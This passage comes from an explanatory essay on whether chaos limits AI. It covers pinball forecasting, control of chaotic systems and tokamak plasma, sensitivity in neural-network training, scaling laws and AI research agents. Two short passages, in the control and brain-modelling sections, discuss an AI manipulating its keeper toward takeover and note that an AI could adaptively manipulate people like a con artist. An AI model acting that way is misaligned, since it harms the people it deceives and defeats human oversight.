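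Chaos does not explain the cyclone result either. All the networks started from the same atmospheric states, and only those trained without suitable examples failed. Their forecasts stalled after about a day, and a small error typically grows by less than 50% in that time. Some models also got the sign of the temperature change over land wrong in the AIMIP runs with warmer seas, where the timing of individual storms did not matter.

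The remedies also differ. Better measurements lengthen chaotic forecasts, but they would not have helped the networks trained without strong cyclones. Suitable training examples did help, and the independent carbon dioxide simulations corrected ACE's response to conditions it had got wrong.

Many scientific questions need only statistics, such as how often a river will flood, how much heat reaches an engine wall, or how rainfall changes as carbon dioxide rises, rather than a forecast of a particular event. Emulators can reproduce statistics very well under familiar conditions. The emulator in *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) closely matches the rain and wind statistics of a global model with a 3-kilometre grid, up to values exceeded only once in a million, using less than a three-hundredth of the computation. Questions about a future climate also need only statistics,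 but the conditions are new, so the answers depend on physical equations or on training data generated with those equations.

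## Pinball and the claim that chaos caps machine intelligence

Some writers argue that because chaos limits forecasts, it also limits how skilled any intelligence can become, however much computing power it has. Their main example is pinball. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a flat, frictionless table with three round disks near the top. The ball moves at constant speed, and the player wants it to keep bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

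### Twelve bounces

Let R be the radius of each disk and L the gap between two of them. Suppose the ball's path would pass the centre of a disk at a distance b. The ball then hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side, hits at a slightly different angle θ + dθ, and

db = R cos θ dθ

A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so the two paths leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

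2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

because cos θ is never more than 1. With Heninger's values of R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. He starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Error multiplied by | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 nanometres |
| 4 | 625 | 63 nanometres |
| 8 | 390,625 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1 millimetre |
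| 12 | 244 million | 2.4 centimetres |

After 12 bounces, the error is larger than a disk's radius, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk could miss it. If a player can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre, the forecast fails after four bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only eight bounces.

*Statistical Characterization of Erratic and Chaotic Processes through Their Extrema I. Thermodynamics* (2026) supports Heninger's growth factor of 5 per bounce. It gives the same system an approximate Lyapunov exponent of ln(2L/R) per bounce, which corresponds to the same factor. If anything, 5 is too low, because Heninger ignores the error in the ball's direction that carries over from one bounce to the next. For a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks, including this error raises the factor to about 6.9 and lowers the limit from 12 bounces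 to 10.

His claim that quantum mechanics forbids aiming more precisely than the width of an atom is wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which raises the limit to about 22 bounces if each bounce multiplies the error by 5. Air and vibrating atoms would probably make the forecast fail much sooner. The correction hardly affects the argument, since 22 bounces are still very few.

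### From prediction to skill

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, turn this into an argument about intelligence in general. They define a superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that some tasks have a "low ceiling", a maximum possible skill not far above the human level, contrary to the common assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform humans at almost everything. AI Impacts, which published both essays, illustrates this with three games. Humans already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while computers have shown that chess can be played much better than the best humans play it. In pinball, no intelligence can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns.

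The argument has three steps:

1. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties soon make detailed forecasts impossible, and more thinking does not help.
2. Without such forecasts, nobody can plan well enough to perform consistently.
3. Skill at tasks that involve chaotic systems therefore has a low ceiling.

Heninger and Johnson qualify this conclusion by saying that there are undoubtedly many tasks at which AI could far surpass humans. They also say that chaos makes intelligence less useful but not useless, and that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people can. Those statistics can also become unpredictable, however, if they change chaotically or depend on the system's initial state.

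AI Impacts is also sceptical of a stronger version of the argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argue that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over long time horizons. Part of their evidence is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve longer-term goals. AI Impacts points out that those leaders may have been chosen partly for other qualities, such as charisma. It thinks chaos may narrow the gap between humans and AI but sees no evidence that chaos closes the gap.

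### How good players avoid chaos

The second step is the weak point. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players do much better than beginners, even though neither can predict a long series of bounces. Professionals catch the ball with a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the chaotic parts of the table and need to predict only one shot at a time.

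This strategy can produce very high scores. A player who loses the ball on 1% of shots keeps it in play for about 100 shots on average, and one who loses it on 0.1% keeps it in play for about 1,000. By comparison, aiming ten times more precisely extends a forecast by only one or two bounces. The calculation about the disks is correct, but to derive a limit on the score from it, Heninger would also have to assume that a player must send the ball through the chaotic part of the table.

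He suggests that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back. A game can force players to deal with chaos, but then the limit on skill depends on that game's rules and layout.

An agent that only wants a high score might not accept the rules either. Gwern Branwen's *Hacking Pinball High Scores* (2025) lists dozens of ways to get or fake one, including paying a professional to play, moving a magnetic ball from outside the machine and reprogramming its chips. Most of these are cheating, so they do not refute a claim about skill at pinball. They are relevant to the broader claim about what a superintelligence could achieve, because outside a game there is often no rule requiring anyone to solve a problem the hard way.

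Critics also object that the argument would rule out human achievement. People cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, yet they grow crops, fly aircraft and build houses that withstand storms. Showing that AI could not do much better than humans would require showing that humans have already found most of what is predictable or controllable. Heninger and Johnson do not claim this, so the objection weakens stronger versions of their argument more than their own.

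### Steering a chaotic system

Some chaos can't be avoided but can still be controlled. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to do this with very small corrections. A chaotic attractor contains many regular motions that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them, but they are unstable, so the system never stays near one for long by itself. In their method, a controller waits until the system comes close to one of these motions, then makes a small adjustment at each step to keep it there.

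The method is easy to follow with the earlier example of repeatedly squaring a number and subtracting 1.9, now written with an adjustable p:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ² − p

At p = 1.9, the numbers jump around chaotically between −1.9 and 1.71. One value in that range, x* ≈ −0.966, would repeat forever, because squaring it and subtracting 1.9 gives the same number again. Let eₙ = xₙ − x* be the distance from this value at step n. If the controller can change p slightly, to 1.9 + δpₙ, then

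eₙ₊₁ = 2x*eₙ + eₙ² − δpₙ

Without control, the first term almost doubles a small error at every step, since 2x* is about −1.93. The controller cancels that term by choosing

δpₙ = 2x*eₙ

which leaves only eₙ₊₁ = eₙ². An error of 0.01 then falls to 0.0001 after one step and to 10⁻⁸ after two. The first adjustment changes p by about 1%, and later ones are much smaller. With no control, the same error would pass 0.5 after six steps.

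If the controller can change p by at most 1%, it has to wait until x comes within about 0.01 of x*. This typically takes a couple of hundred steps, and it happens because a chaotic system keeps returning to every part of its attractor. In systems with several variables, the controller only has to cancel the part of the error that would grow, since the rest shrinks on its own.

Imperfect measurements do much less harm to a controller than to a forecaster. Suppose every measurement of x can be wrong by up to 0.001. A forecast from one such measurement typically fails after about 11 steps, if failure means an error of 0.4. With the same measurements, the controller can keep x within about 0.002 of the target indefinitely. In general, if measurements have an error m and the controller needs a time τ to measure and correct, the remaining error is roughly

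m exp(λτ)

The controller therefore needs to forecast only as far as its next correction, even if it runs for years. In Heninger's game, if a device could locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and redirect it after every bounce, the error at each disk would be less than a millimetre. The game could then last far beyond 12 bounces, although an ordinary table has nothing between the disks that could redirect the ball.

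### Control of fusion plasma

Fusion researchers have measured how well fast feedback works on an unstable system, the plasma in a tokamak. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma, a very hot gas, in a magnetic field. Stretching the plasma vertically helps the machine confine it but makes its position unstable. Unless magnetic coils push the plasma back, a slight movement up or down grows exponentially, and the plasma can hit the wall and put severe stress on the machine.

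*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent plasma discharges in the machine, which is in China, ended in a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical displacement caused 77% of these losses. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for actions that lead to good results, to train a neural network to adjust the voltage of a control coil. They trained it in a physics-based simulation reconstructed from earlier discharges, and it then controlled the real machine.

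The network kept the plasma stable while it was in control in more than ten discharges. In seven representative ones, its average position error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. It was about as accurate as the machine's standard controller, a simple formula that calculates corrections from the plasma's position error, but used less coil effort.

Vertical displacement is a simple instability and not chaos in the strict sense, since the plasma drifts in one direction at a growing speed. The plasma is also turbulent, but the controller can hold it in position without predicting individual eddies. The comparison with the standard controller shows how little intelligence this task requires. Control depends mostly on fast measurements and strong coils, and machine learning has so far brought only a modest improvement. An AI system might help more by designing a better machine or finding a plasma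 shape that is easier to control.

Other teams have used learned controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes one that controlled the plasma's magnetic shape and position and reached its targets in the first discharge without further tuning.

Temperature and rotation are harder to control because they vary across the plasma, and physics-based simulations do not reliably model how they change. Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, instead trained 25 surrogates on about 16,000 past discharges, most of them four or five seconds long. They trained the controller on all 25 so that it would not depend on any one surrogate's errors. They also gave it a summary of the discharge so far, because two plasmas can look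 the same at one moment and then behave differently.

Another problem was that the surrogates learned from smooth data reconstructed after each discharge, whereas a live controller receives noisier estimates. Training a surrogate directly on the live estimates failed, so the team trained another network to make the smooth data look like live data during the controller's training. Sonker and colleagues then ran the controllers on DIII-D and showed that the approach was feasible under difficult conditions, but not yet that it was reliable. A surrogate can therefore be useful for training a controller even if it would make poor long-range forecasts, as long as the controller can keep correcting the real plasma.

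### What control requires

Control is possible only if someone can observe the system, push it strongly enough, and do both before errors grow too large. Pinball players can do all three when the ball is near the flippers. A tokamak has magnetic sensors, powerful coils and fast electronics. Errors in the weather take days to grow, which leaves plenty of time, but the atmosphere is much harder to observe and to push strongly enough.

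Chaos magnifies both a small push meant to steer a storm and every error in the forecaster's knowledge of the atmosphere. If the push and an unknown error grow at the same rate, the push has a predictable effect only if it starts out larger than the error. Today's errors already affect large-scale winds, so a butterfly-sized push would be too small to have a predictable effect. Measurements ten times more accurate would allow a push a tenth as large, at least until the faster growth of very small errors became important. AI Impacts mentions cloud seeding as a way to exert some control over the weather, but says the interventions would have to change daily as new uncertainties grew.

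Heninger and Johnson's argument therefore holds for tasks that actually require a long forecast. No superintelligence could reliably say today whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year. AI Impacts also rejects stories in which an AI says one sentence to its keeper and starts a long chain of events that ends with the AI taking over the world. Chaos is a good reason to reject such a plan, because one early action would have to produce an exact result much later. An AI that could keep watching and intervening would not need to plan this way.

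The same distinction applies to people. According to AI Impacts, the Lyapunov time of networks of neurons is typically less than a second, so even a perfect copy of a brain would soon behave differently from the original. AI Impacts suggests that this would make humans harder to manipulate. That follows only if manipulation depends on simulating a brain in detail. A con artist watches how the victim reacts and adjusts the story, and an AI could do the same.

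### Modelling the brain

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), make a much stronger claim. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might exist and ask what it could do. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics makes it impossible to build even a machine with human-level general intelligence. In simplified form, their reasoning is:

1. The only way to engineer such a machine is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
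2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is one.

Landgrebe and Smith compare the idea of human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and say that machines will never match even the general abilities of a crow.

The first premise is the hardest to defend. Aircraft fly without emulating birds, and the OpenAI system that produced a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations did not emulate a mathematician's brain. Landgrebe and Smith also consider and reject other routes to general intelligence, so one proof does not refute their whole position. But without the first premise, the difficulty of modelling a brain is not evidence against machines that work in other ways. AI Impacts concludes more carefully that if brain emulation turns out to be harder than expected, people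 should become less confident in human-level AI only to the extent that emulation was their reason for expecting it.

The other two premises depend on what counts as prediction. Chaos probably makes it impossible to predict exactly what a particular brain will do beyond a very short time, but intelligence does not require such predictability. Two identical brains with slightly different disturbances would soon have different thoughts, and both would still be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith ask for something less exact, a model good enough to build a machine with the required abilities. Climate emulators can reproduce the atmosphere's typical behaviour long after they can no longer predict its daily weather, at least under familiar conditions. The failure of exact forecasts is not enough to show that no model could do the equivalent for intelligent behaviour, so that claim needs a separate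 argument.

### Chaos and incompleteness

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that an AI agent cannot in general calculate the limit of its own ability to predict, because it would have to verify its own reasoning as well as simulate a chaotic world. The argument combines the usual formula for how far ahead a chaotic system can be forecast with a result Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent system of rules that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. Ganguly describes his own conclusion as a structural limitation and not a complete proof.

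Even a complete proof that an agent cannot calculate something for every possible environment would leave open whether it can do so for a particular one. Weather forecasters, for example, have no general method for calculating their own limits, but they estimate how far ahead they can predict by comparing thousands of past forecasts with the actual weather. An AI system could estimate its own limits in the same way.

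Ganguly also suggests that similar limits may explain why language models make more mistakes in long chains of reasoning, though he offers this as an illustration and gives no evidence for it. The explanation would work only if errors in reasoning grow as they do in an uncorrected chaotic forecast. But mathematicians write proofs with thousands of steps by checking them along the way, and a program that checks each step can catch a mistake before later steps depend on it.

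## Neural network training runs

Research on making AI systems more capable depends on training runs, in which a computer applies one update rule to a network many thousands of times. Applying a simple rule repeatedly can produce chaos. If training is chaotic, both human researchers and AI systems might find its results as hard to predict as the motion of a turbulent fluid.

In plain gradient descent, each training step is

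wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ)

where wₜ is the list of the network's weights after t steps, g is the slope of the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

An invented example is a network with a single weight w, a loss of (w² − 1)²/4 and a learning rate of 0.1. The loss has two valleys, at w = 1 and w = −1, and is zero at the bottom of both. One run starts at w = 0.001 and another at −0.001. At first the gap between them grows by about 10% per step, as it might in a chaotic system. After some 70 steps they are far apart, and they end in different valleys with the same loss. But near the bottom of a valley, each step shrinks any remaining error by about 20%. The runs are very sensitive to their starting point but not chaotic in the usual sense, because the growth of errors stops for good.

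### Changing a single weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured this sensitivity in real networks. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a chosen step they copied the network, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both versions on the same images in the same order, so any later difference came from the change in weights.

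The team tested whether the two networks had ended in different valleys by blending their weights in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each blend. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the average of the two networks' losses, weighted in the same proportions. In the one-weight example, the halfway blend is w = 0, with a loss of 0.25, so the barrier is 0.25.

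| When the change came | Effect on the final networks |
|---|---|
| At the start | A change 0.01% as large as the initial weights, or a change to one weight, produced a large barrier |
| After 0.5% of training (125 steps) | The same small changes produced much lower barriers |
| After 50% of training | Only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights produced any barrier |

Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the team also tried reordering the neurons to match. This did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training and using wider, shallower networks reduced the sensitivity, but even together these changes did not remove it.

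Neither the gap between the networks' weights nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, so training lacked the steady error growth that a Lyapunov exponent measures. The networks also performed almost equally well. In the standard set-up, their average test accuracy was 89%, with a spread that rounds to zero.

These were small networks, and language models may behave differently. In tests on the language models BERT and OLMo, longer pretraining sometimes made later training on a new task more sensitive to small changes.

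For researchers, this sensitivity mostly acts as noise. Suppose repeating a run from different starting weights changes the final loss by a standard deviation of 0.005, and a new method lowers the loss by 0.002. With 50 runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is 0.005 × √(2/50) = 0.001, half the improvement. Detecting such a small gain takes many runs, but it doesn't require predicting any individual weight.

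### A fractal boundary

Some runs fail completely because the learning rate is too high. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps which settings lead to failure in a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Sohl-Dickstein varied the learning rates of the network's two layers and coloured each combination by whether training converged or diverged. One image took almost 17 million training runs. He zoomed in on the boundary between the two outcomes about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time, and kept finding new detail over more than ten orders of magnitude. The boundary was fractal in all six of his set-ups, including one that trained on random batches of data.

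A smooth boundary has a dimension of 1, while one intricate enough to fill an area has a dimension of 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) gives Sohl-Dickstein's values as 1.17 to 1.98 and reports similar boundaries in the type of transformer used in language models. If someone knows both learning rates to within δ, the share of combinations near the boundary whose outcome is uncertain is roughly proportional to δ^(2 − D), where D is the dimension. Making δ ten times smaller reduces that share tenfold for a smooth boundary, but only 2.8-fold at D = 1.55 and by less than 5% at D = 1.98.

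A fractal boundary does not require a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced one by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss function. The boundary became fractal when the ripple was strong enough that the loss curved downwards in places.

Far from the boundary, a small change in the learning rate does not affect whether training converges. Sohl-Dickstein hand-picked the regions he magnified, and he notes that parts of the boundary are not fractal. But he also says the best settings are typically near the edge of instability, so researchers who tune a network well will often end up close to it. They can still test a setting without predicting its outcome. If a run starts to diverge, engineers can return to a saved copy of the weights and continue with a lower learning rate, much as a controller corrects a chaotic system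 before its errors grow too large.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or part of one), averaged over every point in the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It is also called log-perplexity.

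In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss falls as a power law in computation, data and the number of weights, a result that the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain why larger models kept improving. A common form of such a scaling law is

loss = E + A C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and A and α are constants fitted to smaller runs. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor, 10^(−α). Each improvement is therefore a fixed fraction of the one before.

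Suppose three small runs give these invented results:

| Computation (operations) | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.500 | – |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.089 | 0.411 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.762 | 0.327 |

The second improvement is 0.795 times the first. If this ratio holds, the next four tenfold increases in operations will lower the loss by 0.260, 0.207, 0.164 and 0.131, or 0.762 in total. A run with 10²⁴ operations, ten thousand times as many as the largest small run, should therefore have a loss of 2.00.

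This forecast is sensitive to measurement errors, but far less than a forecast of a chaotic system is. If the middle measurement were too high by 0.005, the predicted loss would be too low by about 0.06, an error twelve times as large. A chaotic system magnifies an error that much in 2.5 Lyapunov times. Researchers can also reduce the error by adding more small runs.

### Why the loss is easier to predict than the weights

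Many different sets of weights give nearly the same loss, and training moves a network towards one of them. The loss also averages over many predictions, so two networks can predict many individual words differently and still have similar losses. The weights are like a chaotic system's trajectory, and the final loss is like one of its long-run statistics.

Long-run statistics describe a single system that stays on its attractor, whereas a scaling law compares networks of different sizes, each trained once. Extrapolating the law to a larger run is more like predicting the climate after the sea has warmed. The prediction works only if the relationship found in small runs continues to hold, which the comparison with attractors does not guarantee.

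### When small runs mislead

A larger run can diverge at a learning rate that worked in smaller ones. In a quadratic valley with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by |1 − ηa|. With η = 0.1 and a = 19, the distance shrinks by 10% per step. If a larger network has a slightly steeper valley, with a = 21, the distance grows by 10% per step and is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. A scaling law fitted to successful runs does not predict this divergence.

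A method that looks better in small runs can also turn out worse in large ones. In the example above, the removable part of the loss is 2.0 at 10¹⁸ operations and falls with an exponent of 0.1. Suppose a new method lowers it to 1.8 at that scale, but with an exponent of only 0.09. The new method's removable loss is 10% lower in the smallest run, equal at about 4 × 10²² operations, and 3% higher at 10²⁴.

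Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses the opposite case, in which methods help little or even do harm in small runs but become valuable in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each input, might reduce computation by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A researcher, human or AI, who could run only small experiments might discard it.

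Such methods also complicate forecasts in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without extra hardware. Past gains from better algorithms may look larger than they would have been with a fixed amount of computation. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, because companies are likely to measure these gains every few months. In another of his hypothetical examples, a company trains a model with three times as much computation as the year before, and its new algorithms appear about three times as efficient but are 2.5 times as efficient when measured at the previous year's scale.

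Particular skills are harder to forecast than loss. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never completes it, while one that is right 99% of the time completes it in 37% of attempts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it in 90%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

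Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. It measures how well a model learned to predict text in pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a given loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

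### The change of trend in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released a record of its pretraining loss, measured on a fixed set of its internal code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

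METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Someone who extended the old line from February to November would have predicted a fall of about 0.017. The fall on the new line was 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

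OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to computation for a given recipe of data and training methods. Computation, data and methods all change over time, so the break in slope could have occurred even if the law for each recipe held exactly. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computation, which would help to separate these causes.

Training recipes have changed a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7, or about 44 in total if the gains multiply. They compared benchmark scores rather than loss because the training data differed.

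Several explanations of OpenAI's break are possible:

- OpenAI may have been catching up. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. The commenter criticises METR's analysis for leaving this out.
- AI may have sped up the research. METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that this was already happening at a rival company.
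- The measurement may exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for a new way of dividing text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If the same text made 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by 11% without the model getting any worse. This could have hidden earlier progress and made the old trend look too flat. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

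The catching-up explanation fits the timing well. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. But the first two explanations are compatible, and the loss curve alone can't show how much each contributed. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the fall in loss should slow once the company has used up its backlog of improvements, whereas faster research could sustain the fall for longer.

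Capability and loss changed pace at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist finds that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's loss trend did not change until February 2026, so a forecaster watching only loss would have missed OpenAI's 2024 acceleration.

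Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. The new rate is based on less than a year of models, so extending it far ahead is risky, but extending the old rate requires a reason to exclude the recent models.

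## AI agents as researchers

AI could speed up research without getting better at forecasting chaotic systems. Much of what researchers produce is methods, equations and proofs, which others can check before relying on them. DeWitt compares a surrogate, which outputs the predicted state directly, to a forecaster who guesses tomorrow's weather map by intuition. A language model that writes a method is more like a scientist who uses intuition to find the right equations and has a computer solve them.

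### One equation solved both ways

The logistic equation describes a population that grows until it fills its habitat:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of the number the habitat can support. The task is to find the population one time unit from now.

A surrogate would learn the answer from solved examples. A cubic curve through four of them, with starting populations of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, can stand in for the network. Its predictions are within 0.02 of the correct answer for all starting populations between 0 and 1.

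A language model could instead derive the exact solution for any starting population x₀:

x(t) = x₀eᵗ / (1 − x₀ + x₀eᵗ)

Anyone can check this by differentiating it and confirming that the result equals x(1 − x). Most equations have no such formula, but the model could still write a program that moves forward in small steps of length h:

x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h x(t)(1 − x(t))

A user can test this program by repeatedly halving h, since each halving should roughly halve the remaining error.

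| Starting population | Exact formula | Program, steps of 0.1 | Cubic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.733 | 0.737 |
| 2 | 1.225 | 1.197 | 2.732 |

At a starting population of 2, the habitat is badly overcrowded, so the population should fall. The surrogate predicts that it will rise, because none of its training examples started above 1. Its good results for starting populations between 0 and 1 did not reveal this error.

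DeWitt describes how researchers used o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, to find an exact solution to a Potts model, a simplified description of a magnet that is very hard to solve. A surrogate trained on simulations would have given only approximate answers, with no proof that they were right.

### Which limits carry over

An agent-written solver faces the same limits from chaos as any other solver. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely still extends the forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times, and rounding errors and random disturbances still limit it as well. Much of the computation also remains, because even an excellent program needs trillions of grid points for a direct numerical simulation of a very turbulent flow.

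Other limits come from learning to predict states from data, and a solver for the correct equations avoids them. Such a solver has no spectral bias, does not blur small eddies to reduce average error, and can simulate a Category 5 cyclone without examples of one.

A program can still solve the wrong equation correctly. Rerunning it with half the step size can reveal a bug but not an important omission from the equation, so someone has to compare the results with the real system. DeWitt also notes that an algorithm that a language model writes may itself use machine learning. If an agent trains a surrogate, its results are subject to all the surrogate's limits.

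His weather analogy is less convincing than his equation example. AI weather models do roughly what he compares to guessing, yet they now rival physics-based models, which use only approximate rules for small clouds. A surrogate may be the better choice where the equations are incomplete and data are plentiful, and a capable research agent would need to recognise these cases.

### Searching for better programs

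In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system that improves programs by trial and error:

1. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it.
2. A language model proposes changes to the working program.
3. A computer runs each new version and scores it.
4. The system shows some of the best versions to the language model, and the cycle repeats.

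One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known since 1969. Anyone can verify it with algebra. Another result, a rule for scheduling jobs on Google's computers, freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. DeWitt points out that engineers could understand and debug this rule, which they can rarely do with a neural network that forecasts the weather.

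This process can work even if most of the language model's proposals are wrong, because the scoring program discards them. If one proposal in a thousand is an improvement, ten thousand should still give about ten. In a surrogate's rollout, by contrast, every error becomes part of the next input.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) used a similar search to write forecasting programs. On past data, 14 of the programs predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The gain came from trying many more designs than a human team could. These programs do predict the state of a system, so incomplete data and changes in people's behaviour limit them as much as they limit programs written by hand.

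In *CodePDE* (2025), Li, Marwah and colleagues had language models write solvers for several standard equations, including those for compressible flow. The models could run their code, fix errors and revise it based on its accuracy. Such agents could also help researchers avoid the weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found, because a team that lacks the expertise to write an efficient conventional solver could ask an agent for one.

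### Singularities that forecasting would miss

A fluid equation develops a singularity when some quantity, such as the rate of rotation, becomes infinite in a finite time. Some singularities are unstable, meaning the slightest disturbance steers the flow away from them. An ordinary simulation would almost never reach an unstable singularity, because its rounding errors would grow and push the simulated flow away from it.

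Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, found several without simulating forward in time. They looked for flows that keep the same shape while shrinking and speeding up. If the singularity forms at time 1, the rate of rotation ω at position x and time t has the form

ω(x, t) = Ω(y)/(1 − t), with y = x/(1 − t)^(1 + a)

where a sets how quickly the flow shrinks. Substituting this into the fluid equation removes time and leaves an equation for the fixed shape Ω. The team used a neural network to represent Ω and trained it to satisfy that equation at every point. Errors no longer had time to grow, so more training could keep reducing them.

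The search found new families of unstable singularities in the equations for flow through a porous material and for three-dimensional flow without viscosity beside a wall. For some, the remaining error was close to the rounding error of 64-bit numbers, which is small enough to base a computer-assisted proof on. The search used a physics-informed neural network, the same general method that McGreivy had tried without success on much simpler equations. It worked here partly because the team built known properties of the solutions into the network and used a much more precise optimizer. People designed the search, so the result is evidence of what neural networks can do for mathematicians rather than of what an agent can do alone.

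OpenAI's 2026 result on singularities in the Navier–Stokes equations went further because it is a complete, computer-checked proof. The Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem, was also solved with AI that year, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. Discovery therefore does not always require forecasting.

### METR's measurements of AI progress

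The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up research comes from AI companies. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to estimate how much AI was accelerating its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use.

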